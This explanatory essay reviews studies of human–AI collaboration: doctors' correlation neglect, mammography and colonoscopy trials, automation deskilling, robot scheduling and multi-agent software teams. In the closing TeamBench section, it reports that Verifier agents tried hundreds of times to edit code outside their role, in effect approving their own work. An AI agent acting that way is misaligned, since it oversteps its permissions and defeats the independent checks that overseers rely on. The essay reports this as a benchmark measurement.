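| The wrong way | 22.5% | +4.2 points |

The three changes, weighted by their shares, come to about +0.2 points, which is why the average effect appears close to zero. The pattern fits correlation neglect well. However, the researchers did not preregister this part of the analysis, and they had to use each doctor's stated probabilities to estimate what that doctor knew.

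One remedy is to have the AI report only what it adds to the doctor's own assessment. In the example, an AI that accounted for the doctor having already seen the shadow would report −0.5 instead of +0.5, and the doctor could add that number to get the right answer. In an interview with the MIT Initiative on the Digital Economy, one of the researchers suggests designing AI with this bias in mind and training people to combine several pieces of information. Training may be slow, because few doctors find out how much of an AI's assessment repeats their own.

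### A model of overlap

*A Bayesian Framework for Human–AI Collaboration* (Amin, Bennouna and colleagues, February 2026) builds a general model around correlation neglect. *AI-Assisted Classification under Correlation Neglect and Trust* (Kong, Lyu and colleagues, November 2026), by the same six researchers, most of them at MIT, presents a version of the model for yes-or-no decisions.

The November model assumes that yes and no are equally likely at the start and that evidence comes in many small pieces, called cues. Each cue is equally informative, and none repeats another. The person and the AI each have some of the cues, and whichever has more is more accurate alone. Information overlap is the share of the AI's cues that the person also has. If the AI has 80 cues and the doctor has 40 of those, the overlap is 50%.

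A person who allows correctly for the overlap always does at least as well with the AI as either would alone. The interesting results concern a person who ignores it and just adds the two opinions. Let λ be the overlap and r the AI's number of cues divided by the person's. If the person takes the AI's opinion at face value, then

- the assisted person beats the person alone when r > 2λ − 1, and
- the assisted person beats the AI alone when r < (1 + √(1 + 8λ)) / 4λ.

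For a person with 100 cues, these conditions give the following ranges for the AI's number of cues.

| Overlap | Person alone does best | Assisted person does best | AI alone does best |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | Never | Below 327 | 327 to 500 |
| 50% | Never | Below 162 | 162 to 200 |
| 90% | Below 80 | 80 to 107 | 107 to 111 |

The last column has an upper limit because the shared cues can't outnumber the person's 100. At 20% overlap, an AI with 500 cues already has all 100.

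High overlap therefore leaves little room for a useful partnership. A weak AI mostly repeats what the person knows, and an AI only slightly stronger than the person does better alone. Lower trust protects the person from a weak AI that repeats their evidence, but it also wastes what a strong AI has to offer. At 50% overlap, a person who gives the AI's opinion half weight falls behind the AI at 141 cues instead of 162.

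A weak AI does little harm in this model. Under the model's accuracy formula, a person who takes the AI at face value loses at most about 1.4 percentage points of accuracy by seeing its opinion, whatever the overlap.

The November model also fits poorly with the result that inspired it. It predicts that, at any level of trust, an AI at least as accurate as the person can't make that person worse. CheXpert was more accurate than 78% of the radiologists, so it should have helped most of them, but only 48% improved. The February model fits better. It measures error by how far an estimate is from the truth, which is closer to the measure Agarwal and colleagues used, and double counting pushes estimates too far. In this model, even an AI more accurate than the person can make that person worse, and the team can do worse than either member alone. MIT's press release, published on WebWire as *A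 new model helps AI and humans team up effectively*, warns of this last outcome, but the release describes the November model, where it can't happen.

### Does automation become unavoidable?

Amin and colleagues conclude that if AI keeps improving and people don't get better at using it, AI alone will eventually outperform both people without AI and people with it, which they call "unavoidable".

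The conclusion follows from the model's assumption that an AI improves by picking up more cues from a fixed pool, while its overlap with the doctor's cues stays about the same. At 50% overlap, every 100 new cues include 50 that the doctor also has. If the AI keeps improving for long enough, it ends up with everything the doctor knows, and the doctor can only add noise.

But the AI may never have access to some of the doctor's evidence. Amin and colleagues allow for this by dividing cues into those the AI can obtain and those it can't, such as some physical observations made on the spot. Suppose a doctor has 100 cues, 40 visible on the scan and 60 from the patient's history and an examination, and the scan contains 100 cues in all. Even an AI that reads scans perfectly would then have only 100 cues, with an overlap of 40%. By the formula above, it would need 191 to beat the assisted doctor,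 more than the scan contains.

Now suppose the hospital gives the AI the written history, which contains 50 of the doctor's other 60 cues. The AI can then reach 150 cues with an overlap of 60%, and the threshold falls to 142, so AI alone now performs best. The result changes because the AI has access to more information, even though its skill is the same. In the radiologists' experiment, the history was missing from CheXpert's training data mainly for practical and privacy reasons. A language model can read such notes, so a hospital that wants to predict when its doctors will stop adding accuracy should check which records its AI may see.

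The model also assumes that people's use of AI stays the same, which is uncertain because researchers have rarely given people a chance to improve. Julian Berger, Stefan Herzog and their colleagues re-examined the 74 publications behind an earlier pooled analysis, as wissen.de reports in *Max-Planck-Institut*. Researchers had told participants whether their decisions were right in only 10 of them. Where people received this feedback and explanations of the AI's advice, people and AI together tended to do better than the better of the two alone. No study had varied feedback within a single experiment, so this promising correlation does not yet prove that people learn.

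The model also compares only three arrangements. A hospital could instead collect the doctor's and the AI's opinions separately and combine them with a formula. The Max Planck Institute for Neurobiology of Behavior's *Human-AI Teams Make Better Decisions Than Superhuman Machines Alone* describes a method of this kind, which weights each judgement by its confidence. The combination can outperform both the person and the AI, even when the AI is the better of the two. Doctors would lose the power to override the AI, but their judgement would still affect the result.

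So automation isn't inevitable. It becomes the most accurate of the three options if the AI gains access to nearly everything the person knows and the person never learns to allow for the overlap. Even then, the advantage can be small. In the November model, when a doctor alone gets 76% of cases right and the AI has all of the doctor's cues plus an equal number of others, the AI alone gets 84% right and the assisted doctor gets 83%.

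### Language models as advisers

Kong and colleagues tested their model on people using language models by reanalysing ChatBench, an experiment in which Amazon Mechanical Turk workers answered multiple-choice questions on mathematics, physics and moral reasoning. The workers first answered on their own. They then saw the response of either GPT-4o or the much smaller Llama-3.1-8b, both released in 2024, and could change their answer.

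| | Person with AI | AI alone | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 85.1% | 88.4% | −3.3 points |
| Llama-3.1-8b | 79.5% | 78.7% | +0.8 points (not significant) |

Across both groups, people got 61% right alone and 82% with AI, a gain of 21 percentage points. With GPT-4o, the value of discretion was still negative, because people would have done better to accept every answer it gave.

The main reason was that the workers gave the AI too little weight, about a quarter of what they should have. Double counting mattered less, since the researchers estimated that only about 7% of GPT-4o's evidence overlapped with the workers' own. When a worker and GPT-4o disagreed, the worker ended up with the AI's answer 70% of the time. A simulated rule chose whichever answer was more likely to be right, given the worker's confidence and the AI's record on that question. It chose GPT-4o's answer 92%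 of the time and reached 87.7% accuracy, slightly below GPT-4o alone.

The same rule did 1.4 points worse than the real workers when the adviser was Llama. Unlike the rule, those workers could read the model's reasoning and judge whether it made sense. Discretion apparently helped when the AI was weak enough to make mistakes that an ordinary person could spot.

These figures shouldn't be applied directly to doctors. A doctor has far more private information about a patient than a crowd worker has about a physics question, and Kong and colleagues warn that their estimates may not carry over to medicine. The 2024 models are also a poor guide to the current size of the capability gap. The mechanism may still apply, though. If people keep giving AI a quarter of the weight they should, their accuracy will rise as AI improves, but by less than the AI's own accuracy does.

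### Dividing the cases

If doctors often misuse an AI's opinion, a hospital can assign each case to either a doctor or the AI, so that doctors no longer have to combine the AI's opinion with their own.

Agarwal and colleagues calculated the best way to divide the work of detecting cloudy areas in the lungs. Their rule uses the AI's prediction to assign each scan to the AI alone, a doctor alone or a doctor with AI. They assumed that a doctor's reading costs $10 and varied the cost of a missed diagnosis. If a miss costs less than about $100, the AI should decide almost every case. If a miss is extremely costly, doctors should read about half of the scans, mostly without seeing the AI's prediction.

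This is because, when the AI predicts with high confidence that a condition is absent, it does better alone than doctors do with its help. When its prediction is uncertain, doctors do better than the AI, but seeing the prediction makes them do worse. The most accurate way to divide cases between doctors and the AI reduces costly errors and saves $4.90 of reading time per patient compared with having doctors read every case.

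The rule would be harder to apply in a real hospital than in the calculation. It handles one condition at a time, but a patient whose scan is clearly free of one condition may still need a doctor to check for another. Doctors would also soon notice that they were getting only the difficult scans, and might read them differently. The calculation uses data from doctors who had no reason to think their scans had been selected for difficulty.

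### Breast screening in Sweden

A Swedish trial called MASAI tested a milder form of allocation on real patients. In Swedish screening, two radiologists normally read every mammogram (breast X-ray). Between April 2021 and December 2022, the trial randomly assigned 53,043 women to AI-supported screening and 52,872 to the usual double reading, according to The ASCO Post's *Interval Cancer Rate With AI-Supported Mammography Screening*.

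In the AI group, a commercial program scored each mammogram from 1 to 10 for cancer risk. Mammograms scoring 1 to 9 went to one radiologist and those scoring 10 went to two, according to AusDoc's *AI mammography cuts interval cancers by 12%, world-first Lancet study shows*. The AI also helped the radiologists detect cancers.

AI-supported screening found 29% more cancers without increasing false positives and cut radiologists' reading workload by 44%, according to AuntMinnie's *AI-mammography finds more interval cancers, reduces workload*. The workload reduction is close to what the allocation rule would produce. Double reading takes 200 readings per 100 women, and a 44% cut leaves 112, which is one reading for each woman and a second for about 12 of them.

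Finding more cancers isn't always a benefit, because some would never have caused harm. The trial therefore also counted interval cancers, which doctors diagnose between a clear screening result and the next screening. HealthDay's *AI-Supported Mammography Screening Noninferior to Double Reading for Interval Cancer Rate* (2026) reports 1.55 interval cancers per 1,000 women in the AI group and 1.76 in the other group.

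ecancer's *AI-supported mammography screening results in fewer aggressive and advanced breast cancers* presents this as a 12% reduction. But the rates work out at roughly 82 women against 93, and chance could easily produce a difference of 11. The trial's design could show that AI-supported screening was not meaningfully worse than double reading, and it did show that. The larger percentages in some reports, such as 27% fewer interval cancers of the more aggressive types, come from even smaller numbers of women.

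### Allocation compared with joint reading

In joint reading, a doctor and an AI both assess the same scan and the doctor decides, as the radiologists did in the chest X-ray experiment. MASAI combined joint reading with allocation. The AI determined how many doctors would read each mammogram and helped them read it, but it never cleared a woman without a doctor.

Removing the second reader from most mammograms explains the lower workload, but it can hardly explain the extra cancers found, since fewer doctors looking at a scan should find fewer cancers, if anything. The increase more likely came from how the remaining readers used the AI's scores and detection aids. If so, joint reading worked in Sweden although it had failed on average with chest X-rays.

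There are several possible reasons. The Swedish program was built for one disease, whereas CheXpert covered many. The trial counted actual cancers, whereas the chest X-ray experiment measured agreement with experts. The form of the advice may also matter. If an AI marks a spot on a mammogram, the doctor can look at it again, but a bare probability of 40% gives the doctor nothing to check. This last explanation is a guess that neither study tested.

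MASAI can't show whether the radiologists' discretion improved on the AI's own decisions, because no group of women had their mammograms read by the AI alone. It does show that a screening programme can have one doctor instead of two read most scans without an evident loss of safety. It then matters more that this doctor has good judgement, stays skilled and notices when the AI is faulty.

A trial with two more groups would separate the effects. In one group, the AI would choose the number of readers but show them nothing. In the other, two doctors would read every mammogram with the AI's help. If doctors found the extra cancers only when they could see the AI's output, a clinic with plenty of radiologists could get the benefit and still have two doctors read every mammogram.

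## Colonoscopy and heart sounds: judgement when the AI is absent or wrong

When one doctor and an AI do work that used to take two doctors, patients depend on that doctor to manage without the AI if it breaks down and to notice if it starts making mistakes. Someone who leaves most decisions to an AI gets less practice at making them, and may lose the ability to do either.

### Bainbridge's argument

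The classic account of this problem comes from Bainbridge (1983), in *Ironies of Automation*, a short paper about industrial control rooms and aircraft cockpits. The argument has four steps:

1. Designers automate the tasks they know how to automate. People keep whatever is left, which usually includes taking over when something goes wrong.
2. Skills fade without use. An experienced operator can bring a process smoothly to a new setting with a few actions, while a novice overshoots and has to keep correcting. After a long time just watching the machine, the experienced operator may perform like a novice.
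3. People usually have to take over when the process is behaving strangely, which takes more skill than ordinary work.
4. Automation therefore leaves people with the rare, hard cases and removes the practice that prepared them for those cases.

The problem may get worse with time. The first people to supervise an automated plant can draw on what they learned when they ran it by hand, but their successors never had that experience.

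Supervising the machine is also difficult. Bainbridge cites experiments in which even highly motivated people could not keep their attention for more than about half an hour on a display where little happened. And if a company installed the machine because it makes better decisions than people, the person supervising it may have no good way to tell which decisions are wrong.

Bainbridge suggests letting operators run the process by hand for a short time in each shift, or having them practise on a simulator. The most reliable systems may need the most spending on training, because their operators get the least practice at work.

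### Polish doctors before and after AI

In a colonoscopy, a doctor uses a camera to search the large bowel for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. The usual measure of a doctor's skill is the adenoma detection rate, the share of colonoscopies in which the doctor finds at least one. Patients of doctors with higher rates are less likely to develop bowel cancer later.

*Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) studied four Polish clinics that introduced AI in late 2021 to mark suspected growths on the doctor's screen. As part of a larger trial, the AI was on some days and off others, so the same doctors kept doing some colonoscopies without it. Budzyń and colleagues compared these with colonoscopies from the three months before the AI was introduced. The 19 doctors averaged about 28 years of experience,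 and each had done more than 2,000 colonoscopies.

| | Colonoscopies | Found at least one adenoma | Detection rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the AI arrived | 795 | 226 | 28.4% |
| Afterwards, AI off | 648 | 145 | 22.4% |
| Afterwards, AI on | 734 | 186 | 25.3% |

The doctors' detection rate without AI fell by 6.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5). The number of advanced adenomas they found, the more dangerous kind, stayed at about 0.06 per colonoscopy.

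In the table, doctors with the AI on did 2.9 points better than with it off in the same months, but 3.1 points worse than before it arrived. Neither difference is statistically significant. Randomised trials of colonoscopy AI usually compare doctors with and without it over the same period. Budzyń and colleagues point out that such trials exaggerate the AI's benefit if using it makes doctors worse when they work without it.

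### Other explanations for the fall

The study had no comparison group of clinics without AI. If detection rates at such clinics had also fallen that winter, for example by 4 points, the AI could account for only 2 of the 6 points.

Poland also suspended its national colonoscopy screening programme on 1 January 2022, and the clinics used the free capacity to see more patients from their waiting lists. The number of colonoscopies in the study rose from 795 in the first period to 1,382 in the second. The additional patients may have been less likely to have adenomas. Budzyń and colleagues adjusted for age and sex and still found a fall in adenoma detection, but they didn't know how long the doctors spent looking or why more than a third of the patients were having a colonoscopy. *Augmentation or erosion?* (2026), a review of AI's effects on doctors' reasoning, adds seasonal variation to the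 possible causes and treats the result as an early signal.

Chance may also have exaggerated the fall. The highest starting detection rate at any clinic, 39.7%, fell by 12.1 points. A rate that is high partly through luck tends to drop the next time someone measures it. But rates fell at all four clinics, including the two that started low.

Even if the AI caused the fall, the doctors may not have lost any skill. Budzyń and colleagues argue that the passage of time can't explain much of the fall, because the skills of such experienced doctors are unlikely to change within a few months. By the same reasoning, these doctors are unlikely to have forgotten what an adenoma looks like. They may instead have got used to waiting for the AI's marks and searched less carefully when there were none. Budzyń and colleagues cite an experiment in which doctors moved their eyes less during colonoscopy when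 they had AI. Careless searching and lost skill would produce the same detection rate, but careless searching calls for a change of routine rather than the retraining that lost skill would need.

In a letter responding to the study, van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025) suggest that doctors may be shifting their attention to other parts of the job, such as making sure the camera sees the whole bowel. They don't consider this shift harmful in itself, as long as hospitals preserve the skills doctors need when the AI fails, and they recommend regular practice with the AI switched off. Replying to this and other letters, three of the study's researchers described their work as hypothesis-generating and called for more rigorous trials.

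### Follow-up in Norway and Japan

*Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) followed 13 Norwegian doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies. Each doctor worked first without AI, then with it, then without it again. The measure differed slightly from the Polish one because it counted any polyp (a growth on the bowel wall) of at least 5 millimetres.

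| Colonoscopies in which the doctor found a polyp of 5 mm or more | Before AI | With AI | After AI was removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six experienced doctors | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| Seven less experienced doctors | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

The AI helped the less experienced doctors while they had it. Pedersen and colleagues found that, after adjusting for differences between patients, these doctors did about as well once the AI was removed as they had before using it, so they had neither learned from it nor lost skill. The experienced doctors showed no clear change at any point, though their confidence interval allows a fall of about 5 points between the first period and the last.

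The Polish and Norwegian results could both be right. The Polish doctors were switching between days with and without AI, whereas the Norwegian doctors had stopped using it by the final measurement. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that the harm may fade once the AI is gone. Harm that fades would fit a temporary habit of searching less carefully better than a lasting loss of skill.

A Japanese study is harder to reconcile with the Polish one. *Long-term impact of computer-aided adenoma detection* (Okumura, Kudo and colleagues, 2025) followed doctors at a hospital with AI in half of its colonoscopy rooms. They also switched between working with and without AI, but their detection rate without it did not decline over three years. Pedersen and colleagues caution that doctors may improve naturally over such a long period, which could hide some harm caused by the AI.

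Only one of these three studies found a loss, and it had the shortest follow-up. Okumura says in *Reply to Henry and East* (2026) that studies of the question differ too much in method to allow a firm conclusion. Yuichi Mori, who worked on both the Polish and the Norwegian studies, told Scientific American that there is no established solution to the loss of skill. Clinics can still measure whether their own doctors are losing skill.

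### Heart sounds and a failing AI

A doctor who has kept every skill may still fail to notice that an AI has gone wrong. Schlicker, Tepohl and colleagues tested this with 48 physicians, including 18 final-year medical students, in *Challenges for human oversight in detecting system malfunctions in AI-assisted medical diagnostics* (2026). Each participant classified 40 recorded heart sounds as normal or abnormal with an AI's help.

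The researchers told participants that the AI had been 96% accurate in earlier tests, but they had edited its answers so that it got steadily worse over four stages of ten recordings each. They chose recordings of similar difficulty for each stage. In the last stage, every AI answer was wrong, and the sound wave shown on the screen didn't match the sound, another clue that something had broken.

| Stage | AI's accuracy | Participants' accuracy with the AI |
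|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90% | 81% |
| 2 | 60% | Above the AI's, but below people's unaided accuracy |
| 3 | 50% | Above the AI's, but below people's unaided accuracy |
| 4 | 0% | 58%, also below people's unaided accuracy |

In the first stage, the value of discretion was −9 points, since participants would have scored higher by accepting every answer. In the last stage it was +58 points, because accepting every answer would have scored zero, but participants would have done better without the AI. The value of discretion can therefore be high when an AI is failing badly, even if its answers are still misleading people.

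Only 6 of the 48 participants mentioned afterwards that the AI had become less reliable, and only 18 did so when asked directly whether the system had changed. Their trust in the AI fell slightly, from 3.4 to 3.0 on a five-point scale, but their confidence in their own answers fell about as much and began to fall sooner. Schlicker and colleagues suggest that the advertised 96% led people to doubt themselves instead of the AI. In *Doctors vs. Algorithms* (2026), Vinas, Blanco and Matute likewise report that physicians struggle to learn from evidence that contradicts an AI's suggestions.

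A moderate decline in an AI's accuracy is hard for one person to notice. Suppose a doctor answers yes-or-no questions correctly 80% of the time, and the doctor's mistakes are independent of the AI's. The two disagree whenever exactly one of them is wrong. If the AI is right 90% of the time, they disagree in 0.8 × 0.1 + 0.2 × 0.9 = 26% of cases. If the AI's accuracy drops to 60%, they disagree in 0.8 × 0.4 + 0.2 × 0.6 = 44%. Over ten cases, the doctor would see about four disagreements instead of three and could easily attribute the difference to a few difficult patients. Over 1,000 cases, a hospital would see about 440 instead of 260. Schlicker and colleagues also think that hospitals and developers may be better placed than individual doctors to detect malfunctions.

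This doesn't excuse the last stage, where such a doctor would disagree with the AI in about eight cases out of ten. But the experiment was unusual in that participants had no patient to examine, nearly half had no professional experience, and the AI's accuracy collapsed within 40 recordings. A real fault might be subtler, and a doctor on a ward would have more evidence but less time.

A study of nurses suggests that the problem extends beyond heart sounds. *How AI Can Degrade Human Performance in High-Stakes Settings* (AI Frontiers, 2025), written by the researchers who ran the study, reports that 450 nursing students and a dozen licensed nurses rated their concern about ten past intensive-care patients. Participants distinguished emergencies from other cases 53% to 67% better with AI than without it when its predictions were most accurate, but 96% to 120% worse when its predictions were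 most misleading. A fall of more than 100% means they were more worried about the patients who were not emergencies than about those who were. Some of these were cases that nurses found easy without AI.

### Forming one's own view first

A common proposal is to make people commit to an answer before they see the AI's, so that they have to think about the case themselves. Schlicker and colleagues randomly assigned half of their participants to do this and the rest to see the AI's answer before hearing the recording.

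Answering first did not improve accuracy overall. In the last stage, participants who answered before seeing the AI's answer got 52% of their final answers right, compared with 65% for those who saw the AI's answer first. With only 24 people in each group, that difference could be due to chance, but the result is no evidence that answering first protects people from a faulty AI.

The accuracy of the participants' first answers stayed about the same through all four stages, so the participants could still classify heart sounds. The errors came from abandoning correct answers after seeing the AI's wrong ones, which is automation bias even by the strict measure that counts only such switches.

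Answering first may still be worthwhile for other reasons. Schlicker and colleagues suggest that it could help doctors keep their skills, though they didn't test this. It also gives a hospital a record of how often its doctors disagree with the AI before seeing its answer, which the hospital needs to detect a decline like the one from 90% to 60%. The record would be less useful if doctors got careless with their first answers because they knew they could change them.

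### A chatbot that gives hints

The colonoscopy studies mostly concern people who learned their skill before AI arrived. People who start with AI may never acquire the skill, which was Bainbridge's worry about later generations of operators. *Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning* (Bastani, Bastani and colleagues, 2024; published in *PNAS* in 2025) tested this in school mathematics.

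The experiment took place at a large Turkish high school in the autumn of 2023, with nearly 1,000 students in about fifty classes, according to PsyPost's *Unrestricted generative AI harms high school math learning*. Over four 90-minute sessions, some students practised with an ordinary chatbot based on GPT-4, which would give them the answer if they asked. Others used a version designed to protect learning by giving hints, and a third group had no AI. All of them later took an exam without AI. The table sets the third group's results at 100.

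| | Practice, with AI if the student had it | Exam without AI |
|---|---|---|
| No AI | 100 | 100 |
| Ordinary chatbot | 148 | 83 |
| Chatbot that gave hints | 227 | About 100 |

The ordinary chatbot improved students' practice results by 48% but left them 17% worse in the exam than students who had never used it. The hints largely prevented this harm. Both chatbots used the same model, so the difference came from how the researchers had set it up. Knowledge at Wharton's *Without Guardrails, Generative AI Can Harm Education* reports that the students also overestimated what they had learned, so asking them would not have revealed the problem.

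Students who used the hints did more than twice as well in mathematics practice as those without AI, but about the same in the exam. Results with AI are therefore a poor guide to what people can do without it, even when the AI is designed to teach.

An employer could apply the same idea by having trainees use an AI that points to the relevant part of a problem but leaves the decision to them. Work would be somewhat slower now, but the trainees would be able to work without the AI later. This makes most sense where the employer expects to need that ability. The Norwegian trainees kept their skill while using an AI that only marked suspicious spots, perhaps because they still had to examine each spot and decide what it was.

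### Testing people without the AI

A measured capability gap can go out of date when people's unaided performance changes. Suppose an AI working alone would have a detection rate of 25% at the Polish clinics. With the same AI, the gap would have been about −3 points before the clinics introduced AI and about +3 points a few months later. A manager who saw only the later figure might conclude that the AI had always been better than the doctors.

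An organisation therefore needs to measure how well its staff perform without AI, both before it introduces the AI and at intervals while they are using it. If it waits until the AI has gone, it could miss a temporary effect like the one Pedersen and colleagues suspect. For the same reason, van de Sande and colleagues want hospitals to track performance with and without AI separately.

A clinic gets this information slowly from ordinary work. Detecting a fall from 28.4% to 22.4% with a conventional 80% chance of success takes about 800 unaided colonoscopies in each period. A clinic might collect that many across all its doctors, but is unlikely to for each one. Testing doctors on recorded cases with known answers would be quicker, because they could all judge the same cases and the clinic could include many difficult ones.

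Besides an unaided test, staff need one with an AI that is sometimes wrong. The participants in the heart-sounds experiment would have passed an unaided test at every stage, since their first answers stayed about as accurate throughout. They failed only when they saw wrong answers from an AI they had reason to trust. Bainbridge warns against deliberately making a working system fail more often, because its operators would stop trusting it. Testing staff on recorded cases avoids this problem, and no patient has to go without a useful AI or receive a deliberately wrong diagnosis.

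## Work teams in which a machine assigns, does or approves tasks

When someone in a work team overrules a machine, they can change what everyone else does next as well as their own work. If a factory worker swaps two jobs on the schedule, a colleague may end up waiting for parts. The effect of discretion on a team therefore depends on how well its members' work fits together, as well as on whether each decision was right.

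### A robot that assigned the work

In an early test at MIT, Gombolay, Gutierrez and colleagues asked whether a person or a robot should assign the jobs in a small assembly team (*Decision-Making Authority, Team Efficiency and Human Worker Satisfaction in Mixed Human-Robot Teams*). They reported a first experiment in 2014 and a second in 2015.

Each team consisted of a participant, a robot and an assistant played by a researcher. Together they built a Lego model from eight kits of parts. Each kit involved two jobs, fetching (which included checking the kit) and building, so there were 16 jobs in all. The robot could only fetch. The team had two fetching stations, each with room for one member at a time, and had to finish each kit within ten minutes of starting to fetch it.

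The 24 participants each worked under three arrangements, in varying order: assigning every job themselves, choosing only their own jobs and leaving the rest to the robot, and letting the robot assign everything. The robot always set the order of the jobs, using a scheduling program.

| Who assigned the jobs | Average time to assign them | Average time to do them | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robot | 30 seconds | 520 seconds | 550 seconds |
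| Participant chose their own, robot did the rest | 108 seconds | 564 seconds | 672 seconds |
| Participant | 315 seconds | 582 seconds | 897 seconds |

Teams took 347 seconds longer when the participant assigned all the tasks than when the robot did. Making the assignments took 285 of those seconds, and this would probably fall with practice, since each participant assigned the whole team's work only once. The other 62 seconds, a 12% increase in assembly time, are a better measure of the quality of the assignments.

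Participants had little information that the program lacked. Before assigning jobs, they received a list of how long each team member took to do each one, and the program used the same times. Dividing up 16 jobs under these limits is mostly a calculation, which computers do well. A real supervisor might also know, for example, that someone has a sore back, and this experiment can't show how much such knowledge would help.

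When participants had a say in assigning jobs, they gave themselves 11% to 12% more work than the robot would have given them. Gombolay and colleagues connect this with the planning fallacy, people's tendency to underestimate how long their own work will take. That can't be the whole explanation, because participants could see their own measured times. They may also have expected to get faster. Teams finished the third round an average of 66 seconds faster than the first, so practice made about as much difference as who assigned the jobs.

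Participants were most willing to work with the robot again if it assigned all the tasks, and least willing if they had to assign them all themselves. The researchers had expected people to prefer sharing control. Some participants disagreed with the majority, including one who called it "soul-sucking" to take the thinking away from workers. Some wanted the robot to assign the tasks but let people override it when they were bored or overwhelmed. None of the three arrangements allowed this, so the experiment did not measure the value of being able to override the robot.

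In the second experiment, a person replaced the robot and pretended to write the schedule by hand, but the same program produced it. Participants felt that this person liked, understood and appreciated them more than the robot did. But giving the partner more authority improved participants' opinion of the robot much more than their opinion of the person. Participants who chose only their own jobs took 11% less work than the program would have given them when their partner was a person, and 12% more when it was a robot, although both partners worked at the same speed.

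These findings come from single sessions of about 90 minutes with students and young professionals whose jobs were not at risk. Factory workers who work with such a robot for years might feel differently about giving up control.

### Knowing what the team is doing

A team that lets a robot assign its work may understand that work less well. *Computational design of mixed-initiative human–robot teaming that considers human factors* (Gombolay, Bair and colleagues, 2017) tested this with the same three arrangements. The researchers stopped the work partway through and asked participants what each team member had done, was doing and would do next.

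The score for each team member was the number of mistakes in the answer. If R is the set of jobs the participant named and C is the correct set, the score is

|R \ C| + |C \ R|,

which is the number of wrong jobs named plus the number of correct jobs left out. If the assistant was building kit A and the participant answered "kit D", that counted as two mistakes. The team's score was the sum over its three members, so zero was perfect.

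Participants knew less about their team's activities when the robot had more control over the assignments. This is the problem Bainbridge described in control rooms, where people must take over a process they have stopped following. One of the questions they answered was who would do the remaining jobs if the robot dropped out. But the experiment ended with these questions, so it doesn't show how well participants would have coped if the robot had failed.

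Whether the loss of awareness matters depends on how reliable the robot is. Suppose letting the robot assign every task saves 347 seconds per round, as in the earlier experiment, but a poorly informed team needs an extra hour to recover each time the robot fails. If it fails once in 50 rounds, recovery adds an average of 72 seconds per round, and the team still saves time overall. If it fails once in ten, recovery adds an average of 360 seconds per round, which is more than the robot saves.

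A robot can take people's wishes into account without giving them control. In the same series of experiments, Gombolay and colleagues had the robot schedule people for jobs they liked or disliked. They found that people would usually give up the jobs they preferred if this helped the team. They also found that giving people those jobs could make the team work less smoothly if it left people idle for longer.

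### An automated player joins the team

The robot in the assembly team did the same kind of work throughout, and only its authority changed. In *Super Mario Meets AI*, Dell'Acqua, Kogut and Perkowski (2025) instead studied what happens when a machine takes over a team member's work. Their teams played Dash and Dine, a video game in which players collect ingredients for a recipe.

According to Harvard Business Review's *When AI Teammates Come On Board, Performance Drops* (2024), 110 two-person teams played 12 rounds of a game. After the sixth round, an automated player replaced one member of some teams. Over the next six rounds, those teams collected an average of three fewer ingredients than teams that had stayed together.

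The teams got worse even though the automated player was better at the game than people were. Dell'Acqua and colleagues also found more coordination failures in these teams. When members depend on each other, the team's score depends on how well they coordinate as well as on how well each of them plays. Suppose a person can collect 10 ingredients in a round and the automated player 12. Two people who have learned to stay out of each other's way collect 20. A person and the automated player could collect 22, but if they waste five trips by going after the same ingredients, they collect only 17.

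The losses were especially large soon after the change and in teams of low or medium skill. They may have shrunk over time because people gradually learned how their new partner behaved.

Some of the loss may also come from losing a familiar partner. The figure of three ingredients compares teams that got an automated player with teams that did not change. The working-paper version of *Super Mario Meets AI* describes a design that also brought new human players into some teams. Comparing the automated teams with these teams is more useful for a firm whose employee is leaving anyway, because a new colleague would also need time to fit in.

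Generative AI can fit into teamwork more easily. In *The Cybernetic Teammate*, a field experiment by Dell'Acqua, Ayoubi and others, research professionals working without AI tended to propose technical solutions, and commercial professionals tended to propose commercial ones. With AI, both groups produced balanced proposals. The AI communicated in ordinary language and did not replace anyone, but the two experiments differ in too many other ways to say which difference mattered most.

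### Separating planning, doing and approving

Software teams increasingly consist of several AI agents with different roles, and a person may take one of those roles. *TeamBench* (Kim, Kim and colleagues, 2026) tested such teams on tasks like fixing bugs, repairing data pipelines and closing security holes.

A TeamBench team has three members. The Planner reads the full requirements but can't change any files. The Executor changes files and runs commands, but sees only a short brief and the Planner's messages. The Verifier reads the requirements, the files and the Executor's test logs, then passes or fails the work. It can't edit files or run tests itself. A script separately checks whether the work meets the requirements.

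Many systems only instruct each agent to stick to its role, but TeamBench enforces the roles with access controls. Kim and colleagues compared the two approaches and found similar pass rates, 42.7% with instructions alone and 40.5% with enforcement. But Verifiers tried to edit the Executor's code 256 times with instructions alone, compared with 72 times under enforcement. A Verifier that rewrites the code is then approving its own work, and the pass rate doesn't show when this happens.

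TeamBench also measures how well a team passes on information. It compares the team's score with that of a single agent that has all the information and permissions (solo) and a single agent that never sees the full requirements (restricted). The Teamwork Necessity Index is

TNI = (team − restricted) / max(0.05, solo − restricted).

If the solo agent scores 0.80, the restricted agent 0.40 and the team 0.70, the index is 0.30/0.40 = 0.75, so the team has recovered three quarters of what the restricted agent lost by not seeing the requirements. A value above 1 means the team scored higher than the solo agent. The 0.05 prevents extreme values when the solo and restricted scores are almost equal, and Kim and colleagues leave such tasks out of their summaries.

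The index makes sense only if seeing the requirements helps, and for some models it didn't. Claude Sonnet 4.6 passed 7.8% of tasks as a solo agent, but 27.8% both as a restricted agent and as a team. The team's 20-point advantage over the solo agent therefore can't be credited to teamwork, since one agent without the requirements did equally well. Claude Opus 4.7, the strongest model tested, performed similarly in all three arrangements, passing 35.6% of tasks solo, 33.3% restricted and 37.8% as a team.

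### Hard tasks and easy tasks

Kim and colleagues looked more closely at 155 tasks, using Gemini 3 Flash in every role. They scored each attempt by the share of the script's checks it passed. On average, teams scored 0.5 percentage points higher than the solo agent, a difference that could easily be chance. They then sorted the tasks into five equal groups by the solo agent's score. Teams did 15.7 points better than the solo agent on the hardest group and 8.8 points better on the next, but 6.8 to 10.1 points worse on the other three.

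Adding the Planner raised the average score by 2.4 points, and removing the Verifier raised it by 5.5 points. The proposed explanation is that planning helps an agent that would otherwise be lost, while a Verifier's interventions can spoil work that was already nearly right.

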